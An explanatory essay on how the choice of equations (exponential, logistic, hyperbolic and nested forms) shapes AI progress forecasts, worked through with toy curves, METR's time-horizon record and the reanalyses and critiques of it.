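# How the choice of equations shapes AI forecasts before any number is set

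## What is a functional form, and how does choosing one differ from setting a number?

Quantitative AI forecasting is the attempt to predict the progress or effects of artificial intelligence (AI) by calculation. A forecaster picks a quantity, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, the length of task a system can finish, or the output of an economy in which machines do much of the work. The forecaster then writes an equation for how that quantity changes, fills in numbers from past data or judgement, and calculates how large the quantity will be in a later year or when it will reach a given level. People use these calculations to estimate when AI could take over a programmer's work and whether AI that improves AI would set off a runaway acceleration. The field is young. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the subject, finds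 few independent models and few people building them, and notes that the results are highly sensitive to their assumptions.

A *model* is a set of equations that stands in for some part of the world. Each equation has a *functional form*, meaning its type (a straight line, say, or a curve that doubles at regular intervals), and one or more *parameters*, the numbers inside it. Saying that a quantity doubles at regular intervals specifies a form, and adding that each doubling takes seven months sets a parameter. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, similarly divides statistical models into structural assumptions and parameters, and points out that what a parameter means depends on the structure around it. A straight line, for example, has no constant doubling time. *Estimating the Health Effects of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Strategies* gives an example from air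 pollution. If harm begins only above some level of exposure, researchers can be unsure where that threshold lies, but if harm rises in a straight line from zero, there is no threshold to estimate.

*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers in a model, taking its equations as given. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which equations, variables and links the model should have, and the functional form is a large part of it. *The state of macro-energy systems research* (Moglen, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from energy modelling, where the cost of a solar panel is a parameter and the form of the equation for people's preferences is structure. The paper lists growth rates and the ways one thing substitutes for another among the common structural choices, and both recur in models of AI.

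Modellers usually handle parameter uncertainty with *Monte Carlo simulation*. They give each uncertain number a range, with some values more likely than others, then draw one value from each range at random, run the model and record the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of results becomes the forecast's range. They could also draw the equations at random, but Moglen and colleagues observe that energy modellers often leave structure out of the analysis.

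The omission can make a forecast look much more certain than it is. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) examines estimates of what England's health service spends, at the margin, to gain one year of life in full health (a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY). One influential study put the figure at £12,936, and its simulation gave a 97% chance that the true figure was below £30,000 and an 89% chance that it was below £20,000. The simulation varied only the estimated response of death rates to spending. It held fixed the assumptions used to turn that response into a cost, such as how long the benefit of one year's spending lasts, so its probabilities were conditional on that structure being right. Zamora and Towse changed those assumptions and found several plausible sets that put the figure between £20,000 and £30,000.

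### What AI forecasters measure

AI forecasts often use two quantities. The first is the *time horizon*, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The paper put the horizon of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

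METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A system with a two-hour horizon also may not be able to do every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

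*Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a laboratory gets ten times as much computing power and makes its software three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 30-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that, in training, better software reaches the same capability with less computing power, so improving the software is like adding computing power.

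Each of these measures has a functional form built in before anyone extrapolates from it. METR finds the time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to a system's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. Effective compute treats software progress as one multiplier that applies at every scale, which Epoch AI calls oversimplified. Epoch AI reports an experiment comparing two neural network designs, in which the modern Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM was 6.3-fold in a small training run and 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern is general, no single number can describe software efficiency, however good the data.

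### Three curves through the same points

Suppose a quantity measures 1 in year 0, 2 in year 1 and about 4 in year 2, and someone wants to know its value in year 10.

The obvious answer is *exponential growth*, in which each doubling takes the same time. The equation A = 2^t passes through 1, 2 and 4, and gives 1,024 in year 10. This choice is reasonable because a quantity grows exponentially whenever its growth rate is proportional to its size, as with a population that has steady birth and death rates.

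Populations also run out of room. A *logistic curve* looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the equation is A = 100 / (1 + 99e^(−0.703t)). It gives 1, 2 and 3.96 in years 0, 1 and 2, and about 92 in year 10.

The quantity might instead speed up its own growth. *Superexponential growth* eventually overtakes every exponential, for example because each doubling takes less time than the last. The hyperbola A = (9.5 / (9.5 − t))^6.23 is an extreme case. It passes through 1, 2 and 4.36 at years 0, 1 and 2. Its first doubling takes a year, and each later one takes about 10.5% less time than the one before. These intervals add up to 9.5 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before then. The curve has a vertical asymptote at 9.5 years and no finite value at year 10. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation is called *singular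 growth*.

| Year | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Exponential | Hyperbola, asymptote at 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.96 | 4 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 105 |
| 9 | 85 | 512 | about 93 million |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 | no finite value |

A measurement error of a tenth in year 2 could hide the differences among the three. By year 9, the largest answer is about a million times the smallest.

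People who use a hyperbola do not take its infinite value literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation stops matching reality at some point before the asymptote, much as an exponential fits a growing population until crowding sets in. A hyperbola can still be the best simple description of the period before that point.

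If the forecaster who chose the exponential is unsure of the doubling time and allows anything from six months to two years, the forecasts for year 10 run from 32 to just over a million, but none of the curves ever levels off or reaches infinity. Widening the range, or running a simulation with 10,000 draws of the doubling time, would still produce only exponentials. A doubling time of 1.53 years matches the logistic curve's 92 in year 10, but it misses the data (it gives 1.57 in year 1, not 2), and by year 20 it gives about 8,460 while the logistic curve is still just under 100.

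The forecaster who chose the logistic curve cannot estimate its ceiling well from early data. If the ceiling rises from 100 to 1,000 and the first two points stay fixed, the value in year 2 moves only from 3.96 to 3.996, but the value in year 10 moves from 92 to about 509. METR gives this difficulty as part of its reason for not fitting a logistic trend to its own record.

Something similar happens with real data. Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010), in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, asked whether implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, were worth their cost compared with drugs. They had records of 965 patients, followed for under four years on average, and had to project costs and benefits over whole lifetimes. Few patients had been observed beyond the age of 80, so the results depended heavily on how the model extrapolated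 the risk of death to older ages. One version held the risk constant after 70. Others let it follow a smooth curve in age, and all the curves fitted the observed ages reasonably well. The probability that the device was worth its cost at £20,000 per QALY was 0.67 with the constant risk and 0.06 with the most flexible of the plain age curves. Both figures already allowed for uncertainty about the parameters. Other structural changes made little difference. The probability stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 when the researchers changed which patient characteristics affected hospital stays and side-effects.

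### Turning a form into a parameter

The line between form and number is less sharp than it has looked so far, because a modeller can often write a more general equation that contains several forms as special cases. Statisticians call this *nesting*.

Ord sets out the version that economists and AI forecasters commonly use. Write dA/dt for the rate at which A changes. Then exponential growth is dA/dt = kA, and the general equation is

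dA/dt = kA^r

where r says how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. If r is 1, this is the exponential again. If r is 0, growth is a straight line, and values in between give curves that bend upwards but stay slower than any exponential. If r is above 1, the result is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote. The hyperbola in the table has r of about 1.16. To bring in the logistic curve as well, multiply the right-hand side by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling:

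dA/dt = kA^r(1 − A/K)

All three curves in the table now satisfy one equation. The exponential has r = 1 and an infinite K, the logistic curve has r = 1 and K = 100, and the hyperbola has r = 1.16 and an infinite K. Choosing among the three forms now means setting two numbers, and a Monte Carlo simulation that draws r and K from suitable ranges will produce a mix of plateaus, steady growth and explosions.

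Draper calls this move continuous model expansion. In one of his examples, the statistician Ronald Fisher had analysed Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights on the assumption that the errors followed the bell curve. In 1962 George Box and George Tiao reanalysed the data with a family of error curves indexed by one extra number, where 0 gives the bell curve. In the larger family, Fisher's structural assumption is a parameter that he had set to 0 with complete certainty. In the same way, a forecaster who picks an exponential has in effect declared with complete certainty that r is exactly 1 and that no ceiling exists. This matters because, by a rule Draper cites, a possibility that starts with probability zero still has probability zero after any amount of data.

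Whether something counts as structure or as a parameter therefore depends on how the modeller wrote the model. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* advises health economists to begin by expanding the model until its parameters cover all the structural choices under consideration. Some AI modellers already do this. In Epoch AI's account of the debate over whether AI research could reinforce itself, the central parameter is the return to research effort on software. The feedback loop explodes if this return is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites an estimate of a returns parameter with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. A forecaster who draws values from that whole interval leaves open whether growth will be explosive. The returns parameter may not be the same as Ord's exponent, though both separate explosive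 from non-explosive growth.

The general equation, dA/dt = kA^r, is still a choice. Every faster-than-exponential curve it produces has a vertical asymptote, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using powers of A. He replaces the power with an unspecified function, dA/dt = f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb to infinity takes the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. The curve has a vertical asymptote exactly when this integral is finite. If f(A) is A log(A), growth is superexponential because A log(A) grows faster than A, but the integral of 1/(A log(A)) is infinite. A therefore grows as an exponential of an exponential and has a finite value at every date.

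A fourth curve for the toy example, A = 2^(0.95t + 0.05t²), passes through 1, 2 and 4.29 and eventually overtakes every exponential. In year 10 it gives about 23,000. No values of r and K in the general equation above reproduce this curve.

How seriously to take such in-between curves is a matter of judgement. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case, since r would have to be exactly 1, and the zone between the exponential and the hyperbola looks thinner still. Ord replies that this is true only if one has already settled on powers of A and is guessing at r, so the conclusion comes mostly from the assumed form. If A log(A) is given some probability of its own, the zone is no longer negligible. He also offers a mechanism for it, in which each researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers because people benefit only weakly from one another's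 work. He concedes that the zone remains narrow in equations of this kind, and that small diminishing returns could push growth out of it.

Draper argues that a modeller can't avoid the problem by making the equation general enough to cover everything. His example is ten yes-or-no observations, which can come out in 1,024 different sequences. A model with no structural assumptions needs a probability for each sequence, which means estimating more than a thousand free numbers from ten observations. Any usable model therefore rules out nearly everything in advance. Nesting lets a forecaster rule out less, and it makes some of the exclusions visible to readers.

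The form also depends on the scale of measurement, so a claim that progress is exponential is incomplete without its units. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord, who gives this example, notes that switching between such scales cannot create or remove an asymptote, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. The switch can change whether growth counts as superexponential.

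### A strong claim and a moderate one

These examples suggest that the choice of functional form can fix an AI forecast's conclusion before anyone sets a parameter. This claim has a strong version and a moderate one, which are easy to confuse.

The numbers still matter once the form is chosen. In the toy example, changing the doubling time within the exponential form moved the answer for year 10 from 32 to a million. Even when the form guarantees an explosion, the numbers determine whether it comes within a lifetime. Lowering r from 1.16 to 1.01, and adjusting k so that the curve still passes through 1 and 2, moves the asymptote from 9.5 years away to about 145. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that, in its own model, if the plausible values of the parameter run all the way down to the critical one, the expected waiting time for the explosion is infinite, even given that the explosion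 is certain to come.

The moderate version of the claim is that the form limits which forecasts any choice of numbers can produce. This is mathematically certain, since no doubling time makes an exponential level off. How much it matters for a given forecast depends partly on the question. Every curve in the table puts the toy quantity above 50 in year 10 (counting the hyperbola, which passed 50 long before its asymptote), but not every curve puts it above 500. Over short periods the form may hardly matter. In year 3, the logistic curve and the exponential are still within 4% of each other. The moderate claim matters for an actual AI forecast when the form excludes an outcome that there is some reason to expect, and allowing that outcome would change the conclusion people draw.

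## Can the record of AI progress show which curve to extrapolate?

METR's record of time horizons has far more points than the three in the toy example. It runs from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, to the systems of late 2026. Whether it can support one curve over another depends partly on how METR produces each point.

### From task results to a trend line

METR usually gives each AI system eight attempts at every task and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then uses logistic regression to fit the S-shaped success curve to each system separately. METR (2026) writes the curve as

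p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and h and β are the numbers to estimate. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β says how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. It also fixes the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, and of only 12 minutes if β is 0.6.

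METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. This step introduces the exponential form, because a straight line in log h is an exponential in h. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the previous step doesn't use release dates. Nothing in the method forces the points to line up, so the steady growth is a finding about the systems rather than a by-product of the regression.

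METR's 2025 paper reported that the line accounted for 98% of the variation in log horizon (an R² of 0.98). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) says that METR compared the exponential with linear and hyperbolic growth and found that the exponential fitted substantially better. METR discussed other curves only informally, in an appendix. One was a sigmoid, which METR set aside because the fitted inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was far in the future.

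A high R² is weaker evidence of exponential growth than it looks. The fourth toy curve, 2^(0.95t + 0.05t²), is more than 20 times as high as the exponential by year 10, yet a straight line fitted to its logarithm at eleven yearly points has an R² of 0.99.

A more direct test is whether the doubling time is the same over different periods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times from three starting dates, on its original suite of 170 tasks and on a new suite of 228.

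| Systems released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year at the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the oldest systems on the new suite, so the 2019 row reuses their old estimates. The doubling time shortens as the starting date moves later. This could mean steady acceleration, or one break around 2024, when companies began training models to reason step by step before answering. Part of the change also comes from the task suite. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the line.

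Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures of capability it examined, including METR's time horizon. These three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes those fields well suited to training by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks without checkable answers.

### Four shapes, one record

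A February 2026 reanalysis on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, fitted several curve shapes to METR's data. It used an item response model, which examiners use to score students on questions of unequal difficulty. The model assigns each AI system an ability, and each task a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. A system's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty.

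In the reanalysis, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Each task's difficulty also includes a random amount, because two tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for an AI. This random amount was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length was as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long.

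METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards. The reanalysis estimated both together, with four alternative shapes for ability over time:

- A straight line. Because difficulty follows the logarithm of human time, this means an exponential time horizon.
- A quadratic, which gives superexponential growth without an asymptote, like the fourth toy curve.
- A power law, which could have bent either way and came out superexponential.
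- A saturating curve, which levels off.

The four shapes were practically tied. They differed by at most about six points, totaled over the whole data set, on expected log predictive density, a score for predicting results left out of the fit. All four had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.067.

Their forecasts differed widely. The reanalysis estimated when AI would reach a horizon of 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with an AI able to do all of a company's coding. With equal weight on the quadratic and the power law, the average date for reaching that horizon at 80% success was about April 2031. The saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of even one month.

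That date assumes a randomly chosen task of the given length. If 80% refers instead to a task of average difficulty for its length, the date moves by ten months, to June 2030. This shift is small even though the choice of definition changes the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 Anthropic model, between 0.8 and 21 minutes. That 26-fold difference is less than five doublings, which a fast-growing curve covers quickly.

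The date an exponential forecast gives depends mostly on the doubling time. METR measured a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. With that starting point and 2,000 working hours to a year, the horizon reaches 125 years in 2034 if the doubling time is 196 days, in 2031 if it is 131 days and in 2029 if it is 89 days. So once a plateau is ruled out, the choice of period for measuring the trend can move the date by about as much as anything else.

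Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, replied that the reanalysis had left out older systems. METR has data back to GPT-2, and he expected most of the shapes to fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that the straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The reanalysis's author then refitted all four shapes to the combined data. The scores were even closer, within about three points, and the Brier score was 0.064. The older systems added a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well.

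The refit only partly addresses Kwa's objection, because the scores are a poor test of the trend. The model lets each AI system sit above or below the trend, which is reasonable because systems released on the same day can differ in ability. But when the test hides one task result, the system's other results still show its ability, so the trend barely affects the prediction. Hiding all the results of the newest systems and predicting them from older systems' results would be a much stronger test of the curve shapes.

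None of the four shapes allows a sudden break, either. The author would have liked to try a line with a bend around the time of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fits a similar break to a METR graph of Anthropic models' capabilities. One jump when the Mythos series arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matches the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change of pace, but a jump combined with a faster pace is harder to distinguish from a smooth upward curve.

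### A ceiling that later models passed

Ge and colleagues made the most direct case for a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so the fit implies that progress had already passed its fastest point.

They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. They prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate, and levels off after the last inflection. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore look like one exponential while new ones keep arriving. When they fitted this model, the inflection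 point was in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

Their table compares the errors of these curves with those of METR's and of two variants of the two-part model. Each error is the average squared difference, in minutes, between a curve and the measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | 204 |
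| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible parts (splines) | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues call the comparison in this table "not fair" because they used the same data to fit the curves and to judge them, their models have more parameters than METR's, and they fitted the curves by different methods. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and say that data alone cannot rule out either view.

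The last row shows that the table compares fitting methods at least as much as curve shapes. The two-part model with exponential parts becomes a single exponential if the boost from reasoning is zero, so it could match or beat METR's curve if both had been fitted to minimise this error. Its error is instead more than eight times as large.

The single logistic curve also implies a ceiling, which later measurements can test. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, from August. If the inflection point falls between those values in June, the ceiling is roughly three to four and a half hours.

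Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of the last system in the fit. Its horizon on the same suite was 289 minutes, slightly above that range, but its uncertainty interval extended down to 110 minutes. The new suite raised METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 to 121 and 214 minutes, so a fair comparison on that suite must allow for a ceiling of up to about seven hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate was well past the ceiling, but the bottom of the interval was not.

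By November, the reported time horizon was well above the ceiling. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about forty hours, more than five times the highest version of the ceiling.

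This rules out the ceiling that Ge and colleagues' 2025 data implied, but not the logistic form. Refitting the curve to the new points gives a later inflection and a higher ceiling. The two-part model is even harder to refute. Its forecast diverged from METR's exponential in July 2026, and the doubling time has shown no sign of a plateau since then, but the model came with the caveat that a new breakthrough would restart growth. Unless someone defines "breakthrough" beforehand, continued progress cannot count against the model.

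The original exponential's forecast was also too low. A doubling time of 196 days takes Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 19 hours by November 2026, but the best systems had reached around 40 hours by then. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had allowed for the possibility that the trend was speeding up. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was around 40 hours.

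The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR had measured for systems released since 2024. If growth were superexponential, each doubling would take less time than the last, so the new figure should have been shorter. The two figures come from different task suites, so this is only mild evidence, but it fits a single change of pace around 2024 somewhat better than continuing acceleration.

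The rest of the update's title, *and are getting harder to measure*, suggests that the November figures also have limits. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI systems remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential therefore describes tasks whose results are easy to check.

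Even a recent change of pace can appear on one measure and not on another. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about OpenAI's models. The models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from its earlier trend, while two broader capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

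### Error in minutes or error in ratios

The logistic curve has a small error in Ge and colleagues' table because they measure error in minutes. The effect of this choice is easiest to see at the start of the record.

One logistic curve has a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection on 6 June 2025, and passes through the 56 minutes that METR first measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gives a horizon of about six seconds for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, but METR measured 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. The error is 5.3 minutes, about as large as a 3% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes. As a ratio, the curve is too low by a factor of about 50.

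Least squares on raw minutes gives the early systems almost no weight and picks the curve that best fits the latest few. Least squares on logarithms, which METR uses for its trend, penalizes a factor-of-two error equally for every system. This difference probably explains why METR's sigmoid had its inflection point far in the future while Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had its inflection point in the past.

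The choice of error measure can also mislead in the other direction. In 2025, after METR published its result for GPT-5, a LessWrong post proposed that the time horizon follows the hyperbola H = C / (T − t)^q, which reaches infinity at date T. With q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and larger values of q reduced it further. The fitted T was November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3. The author thought values of q above 3 were unlikely.

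A commenter then found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and had compared the errors on the raw horizons, which favored the hyperbola. When the commenter fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential had the lower total error, 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author added a correction to the post. All three dates have since passed, and time horizons have not become infinite.

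A good argument for fitting the curve in logarithms is that METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. Its interval for an early version of GPT-4 ran from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes around an estimate of 3.5, and its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around 320. An error of five minutes is enormous for GPT-4 and trivial for Opus 4.5, so a method that treats the two alike gives far too much weight to noise in the newest systems. The counterargument is that recent systems are a better guide to the future than GPT-2 if the process changed around 2024. In that case, it seems cleaner to exclude the old systems openly than to give them little weight by minimizing squared errors in minutes.

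### What the axis measures

Plotting the same progress on a different axis can change the shape of the curve. Suppose the time horizon h grows exponentially, so that log h rises linearly with time. METR's equation makes the chance of success a logistic function of log h, so for tasks of any fixed length it is also a logistic function of the date. With a doubling time of four months and a slope β of 0.6, the best system passes 22% of eight-hour tasks when its horizon is one hour. A year later the best system passes 50%, and in the next three years 78%, 92% and 98%.

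Those scores flatten near 100% because few failures are left to eliminate, although on a graph this looks like a technology reaching its limits. A graph of the horizon shows exponential growth that never slows. METR introduced the horizon partly because a score that stops at 100% cannot show whether growth is exponential.

A change of axis can also produce an infinity. METR's horizon uses a fixed success rate of 50%, but one could instead define the horizon relative to people, as the longest task on which AI succeeds at least as often as a human expert. Human experts also fail some long tasks, so suppose their success rate follows METR's curve too, with the same slope as the AI's and a 50% horizon of 100 hours. The AI then does worse than the experts at every task length until its own 50% horizon reaches 100 hours, and better at every length once it passes that point. So as the AI's 50% horizon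 doubles from 50 hours to 100 and then to 200, its human-relative horizon jumps from zero to infinity.

If the AI's curve is steeper than the human one, the switch is less abrupt. With slopes of 0.8 for the AI and 0.6 for people, the human-relative horizon is h⁴ / 100³, where h is the AI's fixed-rate horizon in hours. It still grows exponentially, but doubles four times as fast as h. If the two slopes converge, the horizon goes to infinity at a finite date. Ord's point that a logarithm cannot create an asymptote doesn't apply, because this conversion turns a finite level of ability into an infinite horizon. Both definitions are valid, but they measure different things. A forecaster who expects an infinite horizon may mean that an AI will beat people at tasks of any length, which doesn't require infinite ability.

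Lewis (2026) is more sceptical. He argues in *General capability* that calling progress exponential requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and that no such scale exists for AI capability.

Nguyen and Fithian's results give his objection some empirical support. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the log of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It was close to linear for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems' horizons passed through the flat range between 2023 and early 2025,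 so part of the growth in those years took less improvement than the plot suggests.

The exponential is still meaningful because the horizon has practical units. Someone who wants to know when AI will do week-long programming tasks can extrapolate it without believing that it measures intelligence, although the conclusion covers only tasks like METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated from a general capability index and METR's trend were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on an indirect estimate of the METR horizon, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations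 implied. If that is right, everyday research work has a different doubling time and perhaps follows a different curve.

### How far METR's own choices move the newest points

The most recent systems matter most for telling an exponential from a curve that bends, but their horizons also depend most on modelling assumptions. In March 2026 METR tested its assumptions, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then nearest to the upper end of the task suite. The standard method gave it a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes.

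One weakness is that the logistic success curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower and raise the 50% horizon. When METR recalculated the results as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this performance is strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version with one slope shared by all systems best predicted results left out of the fit.

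The choice of tasks mattered as much. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other systems moved by only 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects the difference comes from a handful of tasks that suited the model. The human completion times are also noisy, especially for long tasks, where METR often had to estimate them. People had completed only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 38 minutes, or to 5 hours and 20 minutes when the published tasks were also left out.

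These differences are large enough to change the apparent shape of the trend. With a doubling time of 131 days, Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would have grown to about eight hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out. Twelve hours is well above that and looks like acceleration, while seven hours and 11 minutes is slightly below it.

The average pace is much more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this would not affect the doubling time if it multiplied every horizon by the same number. The doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR's human testers were more skilled on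 the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

METR considers its choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling choices, often a factor of two in both directions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best systems of 2025.

### What the record excludes

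The record contradicts some forecasts. Straight-line growth has not fit the data since the first version of the plot. A ceiling of a few hours looked plausible on the data of late 2025, but later results far exceeded it. The hyperbolas that reached infinity in 2025 or 2026 have also failed. A constant doubling time of seven months poorly fits the years since 2023.

The measurements are still compatible with an exponential at the faster recent pace, a gentle superexponential, a hyperbola with a later asymptote, or a logistic curve with a ceiling above a working week.

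More data will distinguish these curves only slowly. Suppose that the horizon is now 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, and that it will level off at 400 hours. After one more doubling time, the exponential curve reaches 80 hours and the logistic curve 77. After a year they reach about 400 and 240 hours, a ratio of 1.7, which is still within the factor of two that METR has often had to allow on either side of an estimate. A plateau only ten times above the present level could therefore stay hidden for another year. Forecasters who rule out or count on such a plateau today have to argue from something other than the trend, such as limits on computing power or the effect of AI on AI research.

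## How can an accelerating trend fix a date almost by itself?

Forecasters who expect AI progress to accelerate often assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. The first doubling time and that percentage nearly determine the date at which AI reaches any distant target. The choice of target and the capability of today's systems have little effect on the date.

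### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D, and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The second doubling then takes Dq, the third takes Dq², and n doublings together take

D + Dq + Dq² + … + Dqⁿ⁻¹ = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is 1, every doubling takes D and growth is exponential. If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time approaches D/(1 − q) and never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The table shows the result when D is 4 months.

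| q | 14 doublings | 30 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 56 months | 120 months | never |
| 0.98 | 49 months | 91 months | 200 months |
| 0.95 | 41 months | 63 months | 80 months |
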